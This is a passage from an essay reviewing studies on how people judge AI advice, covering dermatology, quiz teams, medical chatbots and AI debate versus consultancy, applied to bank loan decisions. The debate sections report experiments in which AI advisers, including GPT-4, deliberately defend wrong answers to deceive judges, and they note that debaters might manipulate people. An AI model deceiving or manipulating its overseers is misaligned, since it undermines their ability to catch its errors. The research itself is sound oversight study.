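The doctors mostly stuck to their first opinion, whether or not the AI was right. They kept 85.6% of their correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong, and about 90% of their wrong diagnoses when the AI was right. Their RAIR and RSR add up to 95.6%, slightly less than the 100% that would indicate no ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

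The AI's advice still raised the doctors' accuracy by about 1 percentage point, because they had more than twice as many chances to correct a mistake as to make a new one. Küper and colleagues also report that the doctors relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice, though the difference was very small (an effect size of 0.1).

Doctors who were more inclined to trust technology in general reported more trust in the system, and those who reported more trust relied on it more. This indirect effect through trust was statistically significant but small, consistent with the weak to moderate correlations other researchers have found between trust ratings and reliance. Doctors with more experience relied on the system less. Trust ratings partly predict how often doctors will follow the AI, but not whether they will follow it in the right cases.

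### Deciding when to switch an AI off

People did much better when they knew the subject and saw the results immediately. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with AI partners in 24 matches. The 16 AI systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the players knew them only by nicknames.

The players had to judge both whole systems and single answers. On some questions, an AI partner could answer for the team without asking, and a wrong answer lost the team points. The players could mute a partner they no longer trusted. On other questions, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw two AI partners' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and decided what to submit.

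By the researchers' estimate, muting helped eight of the nine teams score more points than they would have with their AI partners always switched on, and these teams gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have added. A partner's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether the team would mute it, so trust did follow reliability. But 73% of the muting decisions came after the best moment, when the AI might already have lost the team points. Another 18% came too early, by about ten questions.

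The players were also good at judging single answers. They were right 43% of the time alone and 82% after seeing the AI's suggestions. They hardly ever gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. When their two partners disagreed and one of them was right, the players chose the right one 27% of the time in the early rounds and 75% later.

When teams revised their answers, they mostly followed an answer that both partners had given (55% of decisions) or relied on their own knowledge (35%). They rarely cited explanations (4%) or confidence scores (2%). Decisions based on confidence scores were right only 52% of the time, because a score of 90% from one system did not mean the same as 90% from another. When both partners gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time.

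The players were experts who could often recognise a right answer. Up to three of them discussed each decision, and they learned the result within moments. Loan officers have none of these advantages, so the study shows what people can do under good conditions rather than how well loan officers are likely to do.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a useful baseline for all these results: the better of always following the person and always following the AI. People who trust good advice more than bad advice should be able to beat both rules.

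| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, GPT-3.5 (Steyvers and colleagues) | – | 52% | 51% |
| Exam questions, PaLM 2 (Steyvers and colleagues) | – | 47% | 45% |
| Fat in meals, with explanations (Buçinca and colleagues) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Quiz questions (Gor and colleagues) | 43% | 59% | 82% |

The AI figure for the quiz is for one of the two AI partners, picked at random. Only the quiz players did better than the AI. In the other experiments, people would have done at least as well on average by accepting every AI answer.

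### What follows for the four positions

The results on single answers cast some doubt on whether questioning the AI would help people judge it. If a long explanation helps no more than a nine-word statement of confidence, a further explanation in reply to a question may not help either. Questions might still reveal what explanations leave out, such as a claim the officer knows to be false. To show that this helps, researchers would have to measure whether people's confidence separates right from wrong decisions better after a dialogue than before it.

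People respond to accuracy when they can see it, and taking part made people trust the image detector less. But critics can cite the effect of length as clear evidence that people also respond to how an answer is presented. A dialogue is therefore most likely to persuade where outcomes are slow or missing, as with loans. In the quiz, a smooth explanation could not have kept people trusting an inaccurate partner for long.

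The dermatologists committed to a diagnosis before seeing the advice and then mostly defended it, right or wrong, which gives little support to the idea that the system should question the user. Buçinca and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals. Talking seemed to make the participants examine the explanations more closely, although the group was too small to show whether they decided better. An assistant that steps in when the officer's stated trust is high could also miss many of the cases that matter, because people sometimes follow advice from a system they say they doubt.

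A track record is the best-supported way to judge a whole system, if people see outcomes and not just a percentage. The bank could let new officers practise on old loans, tell them after each one whether the customer repaid, and include enough of the system's mistakes to show where it fails. The old loans would still leave out applicants who were refused. For a single refusal, wording that accurately reflects the system's confidence looks more promising than a longer explanation, if the officer can follow up on doubtful files.

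## Whether people can judge a system that knows more than they do

Even if the loan officer knows which files are doubtful, he still has to work out which of those decisions are wrong, and for that he needs something to compare the system's answer with. He may know the subject well enough to recognise a mistake, as the quiz players often did. He may be able to check the answer, like the people who could see that a route through a maze crossed a wall. Or an informed opponent may point out the mistake.

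A layperson who questions a single AI may have none of these. The refused applicant knows little about lending and can't look up whether she would have repaid, and every answer she gets comes from the side that refused her. She can still check some things, because she knows her own finances better than the bank does and may notice if two answers contradict each other. But a system can describe her finances correctly, never contradict itself and still be wrong about whether she would have repaid.

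### Tutors and online participants

If lack of knowledge is the problem, people who know the subject should accept wrong advice less often. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by crediting the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Everyone first read guidelines with examples. In each set of 20 cases, the AI was wrong on four.

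When they saw only the AI's verdicts, the online participants followed 75.5% of the wrong ones and the tutors followed 66.0%. This difference is not clear evidence that expertise protects people, because the tutors were no better at the task. Without AI, they were right 69.6% of the time and the online participants 71.4%. On the cases the AI got wrong, the two groups also made about the same share of mistakes without its help (52% and 54%).

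The averages for accuracy and overreliance also imply how much correct advice each group accepted:

| With the AI's verdict only | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | about 79% | 66% | 0.41 | −0.62 |
| Online participants | about 87% | 76% | 0.42 | −0.90 |

The tutors and the online participants were about equally good at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The online participants were more willing to accept the AI's advice, and since it was right 80% of the time, they did slightly better overall. The tutors' caution seems to have come from confidence in themselves or doubts about the AI rather than from being better at spotting its mistakes. Written reasons from the AI also increased overreliance. When the AI gave reasons, the tutors followed 75% of its wrong verdicts and the online participants followed 80%.

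Other research suggests that experts can do better. *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* (Gomez, Unberath and Huang, 2023) cites studies in which experienced users ignored wrong recommendations, even when overriding them took extra effort. But the dermatologists described earlier, also experts, were slightly more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was wrong. A job title is therefore a poor guide to whether someone can catch an AI's errors. Whether they would have got those particular cases right alone matters more.

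### People who overestimate themselves

Lack of knowledge can also make people reject good advice. People who are bad at a task often think they are good at it, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered logic questions with an AI's help. Those who overestimated their performance relied on the AI significantly less than the others. An officer who wrongly believes he is a good judge of character may overrule the bank's system when he should follow its advice.

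The researchers tried to correct this with a tutorial that showed participants the correct answers to questions they had already answered and explained why their wrong choices were wrong. Participants' estimates of their own performance became much more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves also relied on the AI more appropriately, although the researchers describe the gains in reliance and performance as limited and not statistically significant.

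The tutorial made things worse for people who had underestimated themselves. Once they learned that they were better than they had thought, they used the AI's advice significantly less well and got more answers wrong. The researchers suspect that learning this made them feel superior to the AI. Underestimating themselves had apparently helped them because it led them to take advice.

An officer with an accurate view of his own ability knows how often he should defer to the system, but not in which cases.

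### From familiar cases to unfamiliar ones

Someone who can't judge the hard cases can still watch how the AI handles the easy ones. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) tested whether people do this. Half of the 300 participants saw shapes and the other half saw animals. Some were familiar, such as a circle or a cat. The others were rare animals, such as the markhor, or shapes the researchers invented and gave names like "Scleratice". A simulated AI named each one, and participants said whether they thought the AI was right. They never learned the correct answers.

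After the AI named a familiar item correctly, the odds that participants would accept its next answer about an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high as after a mistake. Many said they had deliberately used the familiar items to test the AI. But their judgements about the unfamiliar items were right only 50% of the time for shapes and 49% for animals, no better than chance.

The method makes sense if the AI is about equally good at both kinds of case. Suppose, as before, that the bank's system is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 65% of the self-employed. If the officer is familiar with salaried customers and sees the system do well with them, he will trust it too much with the self-employed. Pareek and colleagues acknowledge this danger. If an AI is instead worse at the familiar cases, people will trust it too little with the unfamiliar ones. The applicant could be similarly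 misled if the chatbot gets her salary and address right, because that is little evidence that it can predict repayment.

In the experiment, a message also raised trust by about as much as a run of errors had lowered it. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten cases, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Average trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when the AI got worse. Before the last ten cases, some participants read that the AI's model had been updated. They then trusted it about 0.7 points more than people who had read no message, although the AI was equally accurate for both groups. An apology also raised trust, while denying the mistakes was the least effective message.

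### Helping to produce the answer

Some designers hope to make up for people's lack of knowledge by involving them in the prediction. Gomez and colleagues asked 28 people from a university community to identify uncommon birds with an AI's help. In an earlier test, the participants had named fewer than one bird in five. For some pictures, they asked the AI directly. For others, they first described features of the bird, such as wing colour, choosing the features themselves or following the AI's suggestions.

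| | All suggestions accepted | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI | 34% | – | – |
| Described features of their choice | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Described features with the AI's guidance | 48% | 47% | 50% |

Involvement led participants to accept more of the AI's suggestions, both right and wrong, although the researchers had expected it to help people tell when to trust the AI. When participants had described the bird, they accepted about half of the right suggestions and about half of the wrong ones. Their descriptions had no effect on the AI's answers, which the researchers had fixed in advance. People trusted a result more because they thought they had contributed to it. Similarly, participants in an experiment by Zheng and colleagues accepted more errors after answering an assistant's questions.

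Participants rarely said that the AI was wrong. They answered "No" in 5 of 672 cases and "Not sure" in 371, and the researchers counted both as rejecting the suggestion. "Not sure" was a sensible answer for people who knew so little about birds, and it suggests that lay people can recognise that they don't know, at least when the screen offers that option. But participants chose it less often after helping to describe the bird, even though they knew no more about it.

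### The public and medical chatbots

Unlike the AI in the bird experiment, a medical chatbot depends on its users for information. It contains more information about diseases than the patient has, but its only information about the symptoms is what the patient reports. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well members of the public manage such a conversation, in a preregistered randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

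Doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home. Participants chose the level of care they thought each person needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different language model. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service site.

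| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

After talking to these models, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the level of care about equally well but was significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of doing so.

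The comparison may favor the models somewhat, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant. Longer lists therefore had more chances to be correct, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But this can't explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine.

The conversations failed partly because the models often didn't get the information they needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out important details, and the missing symptoms came up later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice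 to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Second, people often failed to pick out the right answer when the model had given it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. One participant relied on the AI because it "seemed pretty confident".

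A few people did better. Some steered the conversation away from a model's mistake. Another held back some information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. This is a good way for a layperson to check an expert, and the officer could do something similar by asking the system about an old loan without revealing how it turned out.

Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did after talking to the same chatbots. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated users would therefore have greatly overestimated how well people do with it.

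The trial took place in 2024, and newer models know more medicine and may be better at asking for missing symptoms. That could fix the first failure, since patients don't know which symptoms matter and doctors have to ask about them too. But it might not help people choose among the answers. The participants were also not really ill. Real patients would have known their symptoms first-hand, but they might have been frightened or in a hurry.

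### Questioning one adviser or hearing two

Bean's participants had nobody to tell them which of the chatbot's suggestions to ignore. In a debate between two AIs, the second can win by pointing out the first's bad suggestions to the judge, the person who decides between them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that this method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If so, telling the truth gives an AI a better chance of winning.

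Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half, and the judge doesn't know which. Consultancy is a harsh version of a layperson questioning an AI about its decision.

Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The advisers and debaters could read the story and show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. In the main experiment, people played all the roles, and some of these people were students from a university debating team. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the adviser and as both debaters.

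Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question but improved the AI's arguments by having it write 16 versions and selecting the most persuasive one. These are the judges' results, where guessing would give 50%:

| Who argued | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
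| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

The judges in consultancy did much better than chance, so people can learn something by questioning a single adviser who may be lying. But dishonest human advisers still deceived them 40% of the time. In 52% of their mistakes in these consultancies, the judges had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. More evidence alone would not have solved this, since judges saw an average of 5.8% of the story in consultancy and 3.5% in debate, yet did better in debate. The human advisers quoted a lot of the story, but they could leave out the passages that would have shown they were lying.

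GPT-4 debated poorly in 2023, repeating quotations and often failing to answer its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). With better debaters, debate regained its advantage in the study by Khan and colleagues.

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as the AI becomes more persuasive, using other language models as judges. Greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. It made them more accurate when they heard two debaters, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. So the critics' worry about persuasion applies mainly when no opposing debater challenges the AI.

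In both studies, human judges were also better calibrated after debates than after consultancies. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgements in which people were at least 75% sure after reading a debate, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. But in the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

### A fairer comparison

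Consultancy may understate how well questioning a single AI works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that an adviser can seem artificially weak if it has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. *Confirmation bias* (2025) avoids this problem by studying "open" consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to the bank's case, since the bank's system defends its own decisions and most of them are right.

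In the 2023 human results, judges rejected 60% of the wrong answers that advisers defended. Since half of the advisers were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of the right answers. Suppose the loan officer had the same two rates with a system that judges 85 of every 100 applicants correctly, and that a debate would let him recognize 84% of its right decisions as right and 84% of its wrong decisions as wrong.

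| Out of 100 decisions | Wrong decisions caught (of 15) | Right decisions rejected (of 85) | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Question one adviser | 9 | 10 | 84 |
| Hear a debate | 13 | 14 | 84 |

Debate would no longer make the officer more accurate overall, and he would do just as well by accepting every decision. With debate, he would catch more of the system's errors but also reject more of its correct decisions. A wrongly refused applicant would still prefer the debate, while the bank would have to weigh the cost of the two kinds of mistake. This calculation is rough, because an officer would probably object less often to a system he knew to be right 85% of the time, and an AI's unintentional errors may be easier or harder to catch than a person's deliberate deception.

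### Debates about science and contested claims

Later studies tested real-world claims, on which judges may already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges judged 70.1% of contested factual claims correctly after a debate, which was better than after consultancy but well below the 84% and 88% that judges reached on stories. The result is still useful because a refused applicant is not neutral about her own case.

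*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) comes closer to a real gap in knowledge because its questions, about ten scientific and technological discoveries, required expertise in the field.

| | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related subtopics | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

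Debate improved people's answers but questioning one expert did not, which supports the argument that lay people need an informed opponent. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. People in the debates started from a lower level than those who questioned one expert, so some of their improvement might have happened anyway. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the p-value of 1.0 doesn't support this. After hearing both sides, people still got more than four in ten answers wrong.

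### From stories to loans

The researchers knew the correct answers to all the questions these judges were asked. Answers about a story, for example, can be checked against its text. But a loan officer has to decide before anyone knows whether the applicant would repay, and if he refuses the loan, no one ever finds out. A bank would therefore struggle to measure whether debates were helping its officers.

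The judges of the stories could also rely on genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. The bank's software could likewise verify account records, so neither debater could invent a missed payment. The debaters would need repayment figures for similar customers to show how much each record should count, and the officer would have to understand those figures.

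With the stories, the judges lacked only the text, and they could understand a passage as well as the debaters could once they saw it. Michael and colleagues caution that debate may work differently when experts also reason better than the judge, and that some arguments may become too complicated to follow. Many of their judges were experienced debaters, so they were not typical lay people. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people over several weeks and kept the 21 who did best in a test of how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers.

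Supporters of debate have a good reply to part of this. An opponent can raise a point a layperson would not think to ask about. An AI arguing for the applicant's loan could tell the officer that the system is wrong about a third of self-employed people, even if neither the officer nor the applicant knew of this weakness. In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read a finished debate. The opponent seems to have raised the points that judges would otherwise have had to ask about.

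The judge still has to recognise a good point. In 38% of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues found in debates between people, the judge had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round, which would be easy to build into a bank's software but would take more of the officer's time.

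A debate opponent, too, can raise only what it knows, so rent payments missing from the bank's files would not come up. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters may sometimes need to ask the person for information before committing to an answer. They add that researchers would have to check whether the debaters used these questions to manipulate the person into adopting their view.
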